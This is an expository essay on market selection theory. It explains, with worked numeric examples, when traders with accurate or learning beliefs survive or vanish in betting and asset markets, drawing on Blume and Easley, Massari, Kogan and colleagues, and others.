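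Relative entropy penalizes errors toward certainty more heavily, so prices can settle on the belief that is numerically further from the truth. Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.7 and the only two traders believe 0.5 and 0.88. The second trader's belief is closer, but that trader's share of wealth shrinks to zero and the price of rain settles at 0.5.

QuantEcon's lecture simulates two traders with logarithmic utility, equal weights and different beliefs about a number between 0 and 1 drawn each day. Trader 1 thinks all values are equally likely, while trader 2 expects mostly high ones. In 10,000 runs of 100 days, trader 1's average final share of consumption rounded to 1.000 when trader 1 was right and to 0.000 when trader 2 was right. In a third set of runs, a fair coin decided each day which of the two distributions to draw from, so neither trader was right. Trader 1's beliefs were closer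 to the truth, with a relative entropy of 0.073 against 0.281 for trader 2, and trader 1 ended with an average share of 0.922. In theory that share tends to one, but 100 days were not always long enough for it to get there.

Making the weights equal in the lecture's example required a transfer of wealth between the traders. Trader 1 owns a share of each day's goods equal to the number drawn, and trader 2 owns the rest. Without the transfer, trader 1 would have started with about 59 percent of all wealth, because trader 2 expects the number to be high and bids up claims on trader 1's income. One trader's mistake can make another rich at first, but that advantage is part of the weights and doesn't affect who survives in these examples.

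### When one day depends on another

The equation for the ratio of marginal utilities contains the probability of a whole history, and it holds whether or not the days are independent. Independence was used only later, to apply the law of large numbers. Assuming expected utility doesn't restrict how traders forecast either, because Blume and Easley show that any rule for assigning probabilities to tomorrow's states, given the past, corresponds to some belief about entire histories.

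The general test is therefore a likelihood ratio, which compares the probabilities that two traders gave to what actually happened. Trader i vanishes if some trader j exists for whom

βⱼᵗ qⱼ(h) / ( βᵢᵗ qᵢ(h) )

grows without limit. One easy case is a Markov chain, in which the chances for tomorrow depend only on today's state. The survival index is then the logarithm of the discount factor minus the long-run average relative entropy of the trader's day-ahead forecasts.

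For example, suppose each day has the same weather as the day before with probability 0.8, so that half of all days are rainy in the long run. One trader always gives rain a chance of 0.5. Another believes that the weather repeats with probability 0.7. The first trader is exactly right about how often it rains, but their forecasts have an average relative entropy of 0.193, compared with 0.026 for the second. With equal discount factors, the first trader vanishes. Traders gain wealth by forecasting the next event well given everything so far, and knowing the overall frequency may help them little.

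Norman, an economist at Oxford, points out that both results take the true process as given. This is reasonable for weather, which does not depend on how people bet, but less so for parts of an economy that respond to what investors believe.

### Why comparing pairs is not enough

Outside the independent case, it is harder to tell which of two traders has the higher likelihood in the long run. Sandroni compared traders by the relative entropy of each day's forecast, averaged over time. But a likelihood ratio that grows slowly and without limit, as it may when two traders learn at different speeds, may not show up in an average. Blume and Easley's Theorem 8 uses a running sum instead. If one trader's sum exceeds another's by an amount that grows without limit, the first trader vanishes.

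*Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich* (Massari, 2013) gives a counterexample to Theorem 8. The running sum adds up a trader's expected accuracy on each day, and the gap between two traders' sums can grow forever while the likelihood ratio of the actual history stays bounded. Comparing the sums can give the wrong answer only when the gap in log-likelihood grows more slowly than the number of days. This problem does not affect the survival index for independent days, because different indices produce a gap that grows in proportion to time.

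A second problem remains even if the likelihoods are exact. In *Markets with heterogeneous beliefs*, Massari (2017) describes a market in which three traders bet on a fair coin, all with logarithmic utility and the same discount factor. The first always gives heads a probability of 1/3, and the second always gives it 2/3. The third copies whichever of these two is richer, a strategy that a growing number of internet brokers offer, and gives heads a probability of 1/2 when the two are equally wealthy.

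While one of the other two traders leads, the copier makes the same forecasts and keeps pace. When those two are level, the next toss puts one of them ahead, and that trader gave the outcome a probability of 2/3 while the copier gave it only 1/2. The copier's wealth falls by a quarter relative to the new leader's, and the copier never makes this up. With a fair coin, the two draw level again about 80 times in 10,000 tosses on average, and 80 such losses leave the copier with about one ten-billionth of the leader's wealth. Since the two draw level infinitely often, the copier's share of total wealth tends to zero.

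Comparing the copier with any single trader does not reveal this. The first two traders take turns falling far behind, and the copier is repeatedly much richer than whichever is behind. So neither beats the copier for good, although one of them is always ahead. Sandroni's averages are equal for all three traders, so they do not settle the matter. Theorem 8 wrongly implies that the copier takes over the market, because the copier's forecasts are never worse than the others' by relative entropy and are exactly right whenever the first two traders are level.

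Massari's remedy is to compare each trader with the whole market. Trader i vanishes if and only if

βᵢᵗ qᵢ(h) / Σⱼ βⱼᵗ qⱼ(h)

tends to zero, where the sum includes every trader. The proof starts from the price Q(h), paid before the first day, of one unit of fruit after history h. A trader who plans well buys fruit until

1 / uᵢ′(cᵢ) = kᵢ βᵢᵗ qᵢ(h) / Q(h),

where kᵢ is a constant that depends on the trader's consumption at the start. Now add up these equations for all traders. The left-hand sides have a total that stays between two positive numbers, because nobody can eat more than F and somebody always eats at least an equal share of f. Hence Q(h) always stays within a constant factor of Σⱼ βⱼᵗ qⱼ(h). By the equation above, a trader's consumption tends to zero exactly when βᵢᵗ qᵢ(h)/Q(h) does, and replacing Q(h) with the sum gives the condition.

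With equal discount factors, the condition compares the trader with a Bayesian who gives some prior weight to every trader's beliefs. The trader vanishes if and only if the ratio of the Bayesian's likelihood to the trader's grows without limit. The copier fails this test because the Bayesian's likelihood stays within a constant factor of the current leader's.

The proof also extends part of the match with Bayes' rule to traders who are not Kelly bettors. Prices set at the start for whole histories stay within a constant factor of the Bayesian's discounted probabilities, as Blume and Easley conjectured in 1993. The constant factor allows a given day's prices to differ from the Bayesian's probabilities, whereas with Kelly bettors the two matched exactly every day.

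Pairwise comparison also fails when both traders are vanishing. Massari considers a fair coin and two traders with equal discount factors. One believes heads has probability 0.6 and has logarithmic utility. The other believes 0.7 and is more cautious, with a marginal utility of 1/c⁵. If they are the only traders, the first takes over. If a third trader with correct beliefs joins, both vanish, but the logarithm of the first trader's consumption falls by about 0.020 per toss and the second's by only 0.017. The less accurate trader therefore ends up infinitely richer than the more accurate one. Attitudes to risk affect how quickly the losers disappear, and so how long their mistakes influence prices, but not who survives.

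## Competition among traders who learn

Most of the traders so far never changed their forecasts. The one who gave heads a probability of 0.5 still gave it 0.5 after 500 tosses. A trader who learns from the results can start out ignorant and end up with forecasts as good as anyone's, but may still not survive. A rival who learns the same thing faster makes money in the meantime, and the slower learner's share of the wealth may keep shrinking forever.

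### What an extra parameter costs

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, and trader X knows only that the chance of heads is fixed. X starts with a uniform prior, which treats every chance between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then updates by Bayes' rule and bets by the Kelly rule. After t tosses with k heads, X's probability for heads is (k + 1)/(t + 2), which approaches 0.6 as t grows.

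After 10,000 tosses, X's estimate of the chance is typically off by about half a percentage point. For small errors, relative entropy is proportional to the square of the error, and here it averages about 1/(2t) on the toss after the first t. These losses shrink, but their sum over t tosses grows like ½ log t, which has no upper limit, so a rival who knew the chance from the start gets further and further ahead.

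Estimating more numbers costs more. Blume and Easley consider Bayesian traders with equal discount factors, each of whom estimates d numbers and has a smooth prior that includes the true values θ. By a standard result in statistics, such a trader's log-likelihood falls short of the true model's by about

(d/2) log( t/2π ) + ½ log det I(θ) − log q(θ),

plus a random term that does not grow with t. Here q(θ) is the density the prior gave to the true values, and the matrix I(θ), the Fisher information, measures how sharply the data distinguish them from nearby values. Only the first term grows, so in the long run the cost is about (d/2) log t. A trader whose prior was twice as dense at the truth has twice the likelihood, but no fixed advantage of this kind can make up for an extra parameter. The trader who estimates more numbers vanishes, even though both traders converge to the truth.

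Suppose the tosses take place in morning, afternoon and evening sessions. X still assumes a single chance of heads, while trader Y estimates a separate chance for each session, three in all. The chance is in fact always 0.6, so both traders' models contain the truth. After 10,000 tosses, (d/2) log t is 4.6 for X and 13.8 for Y. If they started with equal wealth, the difference of 9.2 would make X 10,000 times as rich as Y.

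The constants reduce this figure. If both traders have uniform priors and 60 percent of the tosses in each session land heads, the full shortfalls are about 4.4 for X and 11.6 for Y, and X has about 1,300 times Y's wealth. Chance usually lowers the ratio further, and in half of all runs it is below 640. By this time Y's estimates are typically off by less than a percentage point. The survival index does not distinguish between the two traders, because the gap between their shortfalls, divided by the number of tosses, tends to zero.

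Y declines much more slowly than a trader who is simply wrong. A hundred times as many tosses would make X's lead over Y a hundred times larger. A trader who always gave heads a probability of 0.5 would already have less than 10⁻⁸⁶ of the wealth of a trader who knew the true probability.

Y's extra parameters would also help if the sessions really differed. If the true chances were 0.59, 0.60 and 0.61, X would lose about 0.00014 log units per toss by ignoring the difference, and Y would typically overtake X after roughly 60,000 tosses.

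X in turn loses to a Bayesian who considers only a finite list of possible chances, as long as the list includes the right one. If the list is 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 with equal prior weights, the bound for Kelly markets limits the Bayesian's total shortfall to log 3, about 1.1, however long the betting goes on. X's shortfall passes 1.1 early on and keeps growing.

### Regret decides who survives

*Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025, since revised) extends the comparison to learners who are not Bayesian. Its market works like the coin market, but it can have any number of traders and states, and the traders need not bet by the Kelly rule. Each round's state is an independent draw from the same probabilities. Nobody chooses how much to save, so patience doesn't matter.

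A trader's regret is the log wealth that the best fixed split of wealth, chosen in hindsight, would have earned minus the log wealth the trader earned. If a coin lands heads 6,100 times in 10,000 tosses, the best fixed split puts 61 percent on heads. Even a trader who knew that the chance of heads was 0.6 has a regret of about 2.1 in this run, because nobody could have known in advance that heads would come up 100 more times than expected. Such a trader's average regret over many runs approaches (S − 1)/2 in a market with S states as the runs get longer, which is 0.5 for a coin.

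Prices again cancel when we compare two traders. At any time,

log( wealth of n / wealth of m ) = regret of m − regret of n + a constant,

where the constant depends only on their starting wealth. This is an identity, and it holds for every sequence of outcomes. The survival theorem follows from it. A trader vanishes if its regret exceeds some competitor's by an amount that tends to infinity. It survives if and only if its excess over every competitor stays bounded.

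Here a trader survives only if its share eventually stays above some positive level, which is a stricter definition than Blume and Easley's. By this definition, the two traders who put a fair coin's chance of heads at 0.6 and 0.4 neither survive nor vanish. The theorem also shows that Massari's copier does not survive, but not that it vanishes.

### Learning without a model

A no-regret learner is a rule whose average regret per round tends to zero for any sequence of outcomes, so the guarantee needs no prior or assumption about where the outcomes come from. Gradient descent, which adjusts the split a little each round toward what would have paid more, keeps regret over T rounds to the order of √T. Methods that also use the curvature of the logarithm keep it to the order of log T.

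X is one of these better learners, because exponential weights, with the right settings, makes the same bets as X, a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the chance of heads. If 10,000 tosses all land heads, the best fixed split puts everything on heads, and X's regret is log 10,001, or 9.2. An adversary choosing the results of all 10,000 tosses could not make X's regret any larger.

A regret of 9.2 over 10,000 rounds is less than a thousandth of a log unit per round, which is excellent by the usual standards of learning theory. X still loses to a Bayesian with a finite list that includes the truth. By the bound for Kelly markets, that Bayesian's regret exceeds the regret of someone who knew the truth by at most log(1/prior weight), so the wealth of any trader whose regret grows without bound falls toward zero relative to the Bayesian's. Constant factors also matter, since a trader with a regret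 of 1.5 log t suffers the same fate against one with a regret of 0.5 log t.

Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos simulated markets with two states, the first with a true probability of 0.7. In one simulation, a Bayesian drove a no-regret learner out of the market. Both considered probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 for the first state. The no-regret learner used a rule called UCB ("upper confidence bound"), which bets each round according to one of these probabilities, favoring those that have done well and those it has rarely tried.

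In another simulation, two Bayesians competed, one with these three candidates and the other with 0.5 as a fourth. Both survived because both had the truth on their lists. But the first gave the truth a prior weight of 1/3 and the second only 1/4, and the second never recovered the money this cost it in the early rounds. If they start with equal wealth, the first trader's long-run share works out to about 57 percent. When two UCB learners used the same lists, the one with fewer candidates had only a temporary advantage. UCB keeps experimenting at random, and the resulting gains and losses eventually hid the early gap.

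### When the truth is not on the list

A Bayesian whose list of models leaves out the truth ends up certain of the listed model with the lowest relative entropy. It then loses that much log wealth per round on average, so its regret grows in proportion to time and its share of wealth goes to zero against any no-regret learner. This happens even if a mixture of its models would be exactly right. Suppose the true chance is 0.7 and the list contains 0.5 and 0.9. Equal weights would give a perfect forecast, and the Bayesian may pass through them while it is learning, but its forecast converges to 0.5 as evidence accumulates.

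Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos estimate that such a trader, with an error of ε in its probabilities, can expect to hold at least half the wealth for a time of order 1/ε² against a rival with constant regret, 1/ε³ against one with logarithmic regret, and 1/ε⁴ against one with a regret of √T. For example, if a Bayesian's closest model of a fair coin is off by one percentage point, it loses 0.0002 per toss. A rival with a regret of log t would need a little over 50,000 tosses to catch up, and one with a regret of √t would need about 25 million.

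They also simulated this kind of contest for a million rounds, again with a true probability of 0.7. The Bayesian considered 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3, while a UCB learner considered 0.7, 0.9 and 0.3. In the first 10,000 rounds, the Bayesian held half the wealth about half the time, but in the second half of the run, the UCB learner held almost all the wealth almost all the time. The contest was uneven because only the UCB learner had the truth among its candidates. A Bayesian with the same list would have beaten it. X would be a fairer test of learning without a model, since it needs no list.

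Mistakes in updating can also hurt a Bayesian learner that has the correct model among its candidates. Suppose it has two candidates and tracks the log odds between them. Bayes' rule adds the evidence from each toss to the old log odds. The faulty learner multiplies the new evidence by 1 + η and the old log odds by 1 − η, or the reverse, with equal probability each round. Both weights are right on average, but one error of each kind multiplies the old evidence by (1 + η)(1 − η) = 1 − η², which is less than 1. In a typical run the old evidence therefore fades, although its average weight stays the same. The learner never settles on the correct candidate, and Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos conclude that its regret grows linearly for any η above zero.

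The theorem doesn't give the slope of the line, which can be close to zero for small errors. With η at 0.1, old evidence loses half its weight about every 140 rounds, but with η at 0.01 this takes about 14,000 rounds. If the candidates are 0.6 and 0.5 and the first is correct, a learner with η at 0.01 typically has log odds in the hundreds in favor of the truth. Its forecasts are almost perfect nearly all the time, so a rival would need an enormous number of rounds to profit from its mistakes.

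### Making a Bayesian more robust

A Bayesian's certainty is also a problem when the world changes. Suppose a coin has a 0.75 chance of heads for 200 tosses and a 0.25 chance for the next 100, and a Bayesian considers only these two chances. By toss 200, the log odds favor 0.75 by about 110. The next 100 tosses reduce this only to about 55, so the Bayesian keeps betting on 0.75 to the end. It loses about 55 log units compared with someone who knew when the change would come.

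Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos propose a regularized update as their first repair. After applying Bayes' rule in round t, the learner adds 1/t² to the weight of every model and rescales the weights to sum to one. At toss 200 this keeps the weight of the 0.25 model at about 1/40,000 or more, so the log odds against it are at most 10.6, and about 20 tosses are enough to reverse them. If the probabilities never change, the additions shrink fast enough that regret stays below a constant with high probability. If the probabilities change between n periods, regret relative to someone who knew the periods in advance is at most of order n log T. This guarantee covers only changes from one listed model to another.

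Their second repair handles a list that leaves out the truth. The learner runs a no-regret rule alongside its Bayesian one and switches to it permanently if the Bayesian rule falls too far behind. The gap that triggers the switch grows slightly faster than √t, so bad luck rarely causes one. If the truth is on the list, the learner has at most a 1/T chance of switching within T rounds, and its expected regret stays bounded. If the truth is not on the list, the learner's regret is at most of order √T, apart from logarithmic factors, provided the no-regret rule's own regret is within that bound.

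That second guarantee is weak for a trader whose survival depends on its wealth. In the million-round simulation, the Bayesian lost about 0.028 log units per round once it had settled on 0.8. If traders must put at least a tenth of their wealth on each state, it would switch only after about 560,000 rounds under the threshold formula. By then it would be nearly 16,000 log units behind, with almost no wealth left.

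Splitting the money at the start works better. A trader can give half its wealth to the Bayesian rule and half to the no-regret rule, and never move money between them. It then always has at least half of what the better rule would have made with the full amount, so its regret is at most log 2, or about 0.7, above that of the better rule.

A third approach is to update more slowly. After each round, the trader moves its weights only a fraction α of the way toward the weights given by Bayes' rule. *Under-reaction* (Massari, 2025) proved that such a trader never vanishes against a Bayesian with the same list of models, whatever the outcomes. The Bayesian vanishes if some mixture of the models is more accurate than any single one and α is small enough.

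An earlier draft, *On the survival of agents that under-react to information* (2020), gives an example with a fair coin and two models, which put the probability of heads at 0.4 and 0.7. The Bayesian settles on 0.4. With α at 0.2, the slower trader keeps some weight on both models, its forecasts stay mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, and the Bayesian's share of wealth falls toward zero. If the two start with equal wealth and bet by the Kelly rule, the slower trader always has at least 1/32 as much as the Bayesian. The slower trader would still lose to X, because its forecasts move with every toss and never settle on 0.5. Bottazzi, Giachini and Ottaviani (2023) found in *Market selection and learning under model misspecification* that the advantage of slow updating can disappear when the true process is of a kind that none of the models can represent.

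### Keeping both kinds of learner

Selection favors fast learners when the true model is available and robust ones when it is not. A reasoner with limited computing power will often lack the true model, because it can run only some models and the process it wants to predict may be more complicated than any of them. Its time may also be limited, and over a few thousand rounds a fast learner that is slightly wrong can do better than a slow one that will eventually be right.

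A designer who uses the whole market as the reasoner doesn't have to choose between a Bayesian and a no-regret learner, and so doesn't need to know beforehand whether the Bayesian's hypotheses include the true one. If the two traders enter with equal wealth and bet by the Kelly rule, the market's cumulative log loss is at most log 2 above that of the better trader.

The designer may still care about losing traders if the world can change. Wealth shares among Kelly bettors follow Bayes' rule, so a market of traders with fixed beliefs adapts as slowly as the Bayesian in the 300-toss example. By toss 200, the trader who believes the coin's bias is 0.25 has about e⁻¹¹⁰ of the other's wealth and cannot move the price. As a direct counterpart to the regularized update, the designer can tax all traders in proportion to their wealth after round t and pay each an equal grant, so that no trader's share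 falls much below 1/t². The tax soon becomes negligible, but the grants leave a losing trader with enough money to recover within a few dozen rounds if its model becomes the right one.

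## When accurate beliefs lose

The theorem that wealth goes to accurate forecasters assumes that traders are equally patient and plan over the whole future, that the supply of fruit is bounded, and that the market is complete. If any of these conditions fails, a trader who knows the true probabilities can see their share of the wealth shrink toward zero.

### Spending too much

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6. One trader knows this and has a discount factor of 0.95. Another thinks the coin is fair but is more patient, with a discount factor of 0.98. The correct trader's survival index is log 0.95, or about −0.051. The mistaken trader's index is log 0.98 minus a relative entropy of 0.020, or about −0.040. The mistaken trader therefore dominates, and the price of heads converges to 0.5.

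If both have logarithmic utility, the correct trader spends 5 percent of their wealth each round and the mistaken trader spends 2 percent. Relative to the mistaken trader, the correct trader gains 0.020 in log wealth per toss from better bets but loses 0.031 from higher spending. If they start with equal wealth, the mistaken trader typically has about 240 times as much after 500 tosses, although the correct trader is still ahead in about 11 percent of runs. At these discount factors, the more patient trader, who spends 2 percent, would win in the long run with any belief between about 0.48 and 0.71.

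Wealth shares in this market no longer follow Bayes' rule. Each round multiplies the odds in favor of the fair-coin hypothesis by 0.98/0.95, whatever the toss shows, and the evidence against that hypothesis is too weak to offset this. A designer can prevent the problem by setting one saving rate for all traders, and traders in logical induction have nothing to spend their winnings on.

Paying for accurate beliefs reduces a trader's wealth just as consuming more does. Suppose all traders are equally patient, but one pays 3 percent of their wealth each round to learn the coin's true chance of heads. The fee lowers the trader's log wealth by 0.030 per round, while knowing the true chance raises it by only 0.020 compared with believing the coin is fair. Blume and Easley mention a 2005 result by the economist Emanuela Sciubba that uninformed traders do not vanish when informed ones have to pay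 for their information. They also describe a parallel result for firms, published by Dutta and Radner in 1999, that a firm that maximizes the expected discounted value of its dividends fails in finite time with probability one, while firms that follow other rules have some chance of lasting forever.

### Growing economies

Now suppose that the total amount of fruit has no upper limit. Its logarithm rises by g each round, and trader i's marginal utility is 1/c raised to the power γᵢ. The ratio of two traders' marginal utilities still grows at a rate equal to the difference in their survival indices. But marginal utility now falls even for a trader who keeps a constant share of the fruit, by γᵢg log units per round. Blume and Easley work out the consequence for two traders. In the notation used here, the trader with the highest value of

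log βᵢ − D(p, qᵢ) − γᵢ g

dominates.

Suppose the coin again has a 0.6 chance of heads and two traders have the same discount factor. One has correct beliefs and is cautious, with γ = 5. The other believes the coin is fair and has logarithmic utility, so γ = 1. If the economy grows by 2 percent a round, growth and error together lower the correct trader's index by 0.10 and the other's by only 0.04, so the mistaken trader wins. The same happens at any growth rate above about half a percent. The correct trader's consumption still rises by about 0.8 percent a round, but the economy grows faster, so their share tends to zero.

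Economists call γ relative risk aversion, but Blume and Easley call the name misleading here because γ would have the same effect if nothing were uncertain. A trader with a high γ gets little extra benefit from fruit in a rich future, so he saves less for it. A high γ is an advantage in a shrinking economy. If all traders have the same γ, growth lowers every index by the same amount and the original ranking holds, which fits the result for bounded risk aversion in *Market Selection*.

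Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2004), in *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders*, remove saving altogether. Their traders consume only once, at a final date T, when a stock pays its single dividend. The expected dividend grows at a rate μ, with random fluctuations of size σ. One trader knows μ. The other believes the rate is μ + ησ², so a positive η means optimism. Both have the same γ, and each starts with half the stock. From the formulas in the paper, as T increases,

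(1/T) log( mistaken trader's consumption / correct trader's consumption ) → (ησ²/γ) (γ − 1 − η/2).

With logarithmic utility, γ is 1 and the right-hand side is negative for any mistake, so the correct trader wins. With a higher γ, pessimists still lose, as do optimists with η above 2(γ − 1), but an optimist with η between 0 and 2(γ − 1) outlasts the correct trader. This range can be wide. In one of the paper's illustrations, μ is 12 percent, σ is 18 percent and γ is 5, so anyone who expects growth of between 12 and about 38 percent would outlast the correct trader.

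Optimism helps because a correct trader with γ above 1 invests too cautiously for the fastest growth, and an optimist's mistake offsets some of that caution. The traders' weights in the sum of utilities stayed fixed in the earlier theorem, but here each horizon T is a separate market with its own weights. An optimist sells expensive claims on poor outcomes and buys cheap claims on rich ones, so the same half share of the stock gives the optimist a weight that grows exponentially with T.

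### Moving prices with almost no wealth

A trader who has lost nearly everything may still affect prices. Kogan and colleagues illustrate this with a stock that pays a dividend between 0 and 1, where low dividends are less likely than high ones. At first, a single trader with logarithmic utility owns the market, and a share costs half as much as a bond that always pays 1. A second trader then arrives and wants 99 percent of any dividend below 0.01, and an amount of about 0.01 if the dividend is higher. This costs only about 3 percent of the market's wealth, but the stock price falls from 0.50 to 0.25 bonds. The chance of a dividend below 0.01 is only 1 in 10,000, but it would now leave the first trader with almost nothing, so a bond that pays even then becomes much more valuable.

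Over long periods, mistaken beliefs can keep affecting prices even after the traders who hold them have lost almost all their wealth. Kogan and colleagues consider a pessimist with logarithmic utility, with η = −2, σ at 15 percent and a horizon of 400 years. On the most likely path, the pessimist has about 0.1 percent of the wealth after 150 years. By the paper's price formula, the stock still costs only about a ninetieth of what it would without the pessimist.

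The price of a bond, measured in shares of stock, is still a wealth-weighted average of what the two traders think a bond is worth. The pessimist has almost no weight in this average but values a bond at about 77,000 times as many shares as the correct trader does, so he can still have a large effect on the price. In a market of Kelly bettors, a trader with so little wealth cannot have a large effect on the price of an Arrow security, because every trader values one between 0 and 1. A trader with 0.1 percent of the wealth can move its price by at most 0.001.

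The pessimist's influence eventually fades too. Kogan and colleagues show that, for long horizons, a vanishing pessimist affects the stock price for a fraction 2/(2γ − η) of the time until T, which is half in this example. The same formula applies to a correct trader who is losing to a moderate optimist.

### High returns and slow growth

Noise traders are investors who act on signals that contain no information. De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1989) argue in *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* that noise traders' changing opinions make prices risky, which discourages rational investors from betting heavily against them. By taking on more of this risk, noise traders can earn higher expected returns than rational investors. The model fixed the number of noise traders in advance, so it could not show whether they survive.

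In *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets*, De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1991) consider noise traders who misjudge how variable returns are and do not affect prices. They conclude that these traders can come to dominate the market even though they take excessive risks and consume more.

Blume and Easley reply that a high expected return is not the same as fast growth. Kelly's gambler who bets everything is an extreme example of the difference. De Long and his coauthors knew that individual noise traders tend to do badly, but argued that a lucky few do well enough to keep the group rich. Blume and Easley test this argument with a simple model in which each trader bets on a separate coin.

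Each coin lands heads with probability p, and a correct bet pays twice the stake. All traders have the same discount factor β and the same γ. A trader who believes the chance of heads is q decides how much to save and how to divide it between heads and tails. Multiplying the best saving rate by the best division and by the payoff of 2 shows that each toss multiplies the trader's wealth by

(2βq)^(1/γ) after heads, and (2β(1 − q))^(1/γ) after tails.

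Taking logarithms and applying the law of large numbers gives, for traders i and j,

(1/t) log( wealth of i / wealth of j ) → (1/γ) ( D(p, qⱼ) − D(p, qᵢ) ).

A correct trader therefore outgrows a mistaken one for any γ. (Blume and Easley print the factor as 1/(1 − γ), apparently a misprint, since correct traders would then lose whenever γ was above 1.)

Suppose p is 0.6, everyone has logarithmic utility, and equal numbers of informed traders and noise traders start with equal wealth. The noise traders believe the chance of heads is 0.9. Each toss multiplies an informed trader's average wealth by 1.04β and a noise trader's by 1.16β. With infinitely many traders of each kind, these averages are exact, and after 100 tosses the noise traders as a group have about 55,000 times as much wealth as the informed group. But a typical informed trader then has about 3 × 10¹³ times as much wealth as a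 typical noise trader.

Noise traders own nearly all the wealth in the long run if the number of traders goes to infinity before time does, but informed traders do if the number of traders stays fixed, however large, while time goes to infinity. Blume and Easley defend the second order because real economies have finitely many traders, and they call the first "merely a mathematical artifact." The noise traders' average wealth after 100 tosses depends on those who have seen about 93 heads, and a given trader has less than one chance in ten trillion of seeing that many.

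Their objection holds in the long run, but the group effect does occur at first. With a million traders of each kind, the noise traders are typically still ahead after 100 tosses and far behind after 200. The time until the informed traders overtake them grows with the logarithm of the number of traders, so squaring the number of each kind would roughly double that time.

Blume and Easley also object that noise traders do not affect prices in the 1991 paper, so the traders are not really trading with each other. Their own coin model has the same limitation, because a correct bet always pays double. Kogan and colleagues add that noise traders may keep affecting prices after losing most of their wealth, which can make it harder for them to recover.

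*Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (Zhang, 2026) found that rational and less rational traders can coexist forever if each group profits from the other's presence. But the paper assumes this mutual benefit and has no prices or trades from which to derive it, so it is weak evidence about market selection.

### Missing bets

Traders can profit from someone's mistake only if the market offers a bet on it. In an example from Blume and Easley, two traders buy the same asset from a third. Each day, the asset doubles whatever they invest. One trader knows this, while the other expects it to triple the investment and never learns otherwise.

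Both have a marginal utility of 1/√c and a discount factor of about 0.35. With these preferences, a trader who expects each unit saved to return R units saves a fraction R/8 of their wealth. The correct trader saves a quarter and the optimist saves three eighths. Since savings really double, the correct trader's wealth halves every day while the optimist's falls by only a quarter. If they are equally rich on day 1, the correct trader's share of their combined wealth on day t is

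1 / ( 1 + (3/2)^(t−1) ),

which is less than 2 percent by day 11.

The optimist ends up poorer than planned, but the correct trader cannot collect the difference. If the two could bet on whether the asset will double or triple, the optimist would stake everything on "triple" and lose it at once. However, no price could balance a market between two people who are each certain of opposite outcomes, so Blume and Easley constructed a more complicated version with less extreme beliefs. In that version, adding the missing bets makes the optimist vanish.

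Optimism helps in this example only because of the traders' preferences. With logarithmic utility, the fraction they save would not depend on the return they expect, so the mistake would do no harm. With a γ above 1, traders who expect high returns save less, and a pessimist would outlast a trader with accurate beliefs.

Patience doesn't guarantee survival either. Blume and Easley describe a 2006 paper by Beker and Chattopadhyay on a market in which traders can hold only money and one risky asset. In one of its examples, the market drives out a patient trader with correct beliefs. Beker and Chattopadhyay also find that such markets commonly drive out some trader, but that beliefs don't determine which one.

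Coury and Sciubba (2009), in *Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets*, reach a more general conclusion by asking what a trader's behavior reveals about their beliefs. Each security's price must match the trader's own valuation of it, which gives one equation per security, and the unknowns are the probabilities the trader assigns to the states. Only one set of probabilities fits if there are as many independent securities as states, but many sets fit if there are fewer.

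For example, suppose tomorrow may be rainy, cloudy or dry, each with a true probability of one third. The only securities are a bond that pays 1 in any weather and a share that pays 2 if it rains, 1 if it is cloudy and 0 if it is dry. Both cost the same. A risk-averse trader with correct beliefs, whose income does not depend on the weather, buys no shares because the share pays 1 on average, like the bond. The same trader would also buy no shares if they wrongly gave cloudy weather a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each, so if they survive with the correct beliefs, they also survive with the wrong ones.

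The mistake in this example doesn't affect prices, but Coury and Sciubba also construct markets in which a mistake does. They start with two traders who have no reason to trade. They then give the second a lower discount factor, which makes her less patient, and wrong beliefs that offset this, so she still has no reason to trade. For instance, an impatient person normally wants to borrow, but may not if she is too gloomy about her future income. The second trader survives even though her beliefs can be far from correct, and prices would change if she learned the truth.

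Traders may be better off when some bets are unavailable. In *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (2015), Blume, Cogley and colleagues judge markets by how well off traders would be according to the true probabilities. If traders are equally patient, an allocation that is optimal by this standard never lets anyone's consumption tend to zero, so a complete market that drives out mistaken traders cannot be optimal. In a small example, two people with logarithmic utility give an event probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. After betting, each ends up with 0.6 units of consumption in the state they think more likely and 0.4 in the other. Both would be better off with half a unit in each state, but only if the event's true probability is between about 0.45 and 0.55. A designer who cares only about a reasoner's forecasts has no such reason to protect the traders.

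### Rules that respond to prices

The bold trader in the earlier coin example made up for badly sized bets by saving more. Bottazzi and Dindo (2013), in *Selection in asset markets*, study what happens when traders cannot do this. Their traders reinvest everything and look only one round ahead. For a bet on heads or tails, the trader's best division of wealth satisfies

log odds of division = (1/γ) × log odds of belief + (1 − 1/γ) × log odds of price,

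where the odds of the division are the money on heads divided by the money on tails. A Kelly bettor has γ = 1 and ignores the price. A cautious trader with γ = 2 bets halfway between their belief and the price, in terms of log odds. A bold trader with γ = 0.5 doubles the log odds of their belief and subtracts those of the price, and so overreacts to any disagreement with the market.

In the first example, the coin is fair. A Kelly bettor gives heads a probability of 0.25, and a bold trader gives it 0.65, which is more accurate. When the Kelly bettor has nearly all the wealth, the price is near 0.25 and the bold trader puts 91 percent of their wealth on heads. That bet is so extreme that the bold trader loses money to the Kelly bettor over time, despite having the better forecast. When the bold trader has nearly all the wealth, the price is near 0.65, the bold trader's bets match it, and the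 Kelly bettor loses.

Either trader can therefore take over, and the price may settle at 0.25 or at 0.65. The bold trader's share of the wealth grows on average only while it is above about 57 percent. Bottazzi and Dindo show two simulations that start from equal wealth, and each trader takes over in one of them.

The second example keeps the same beliefs but makes the less accurate trader more cautious, with a γ of 2, and the other a Kelly bettor. When the Kelly bettor is rich, the price is near 0.65 and the cautious trader puts 44 percent on heads. This is closer to the true 50 percent than either trader's belief, so the cautious trader gains. When the cautious trader is rich, the price is near 0.25 and the Kelly bettor gains. Neither trader wins permanently, and the price keeps moving between 0.25 and 0.65. An observer who took the price as the probability of heads might conclude that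 the coin was changing.

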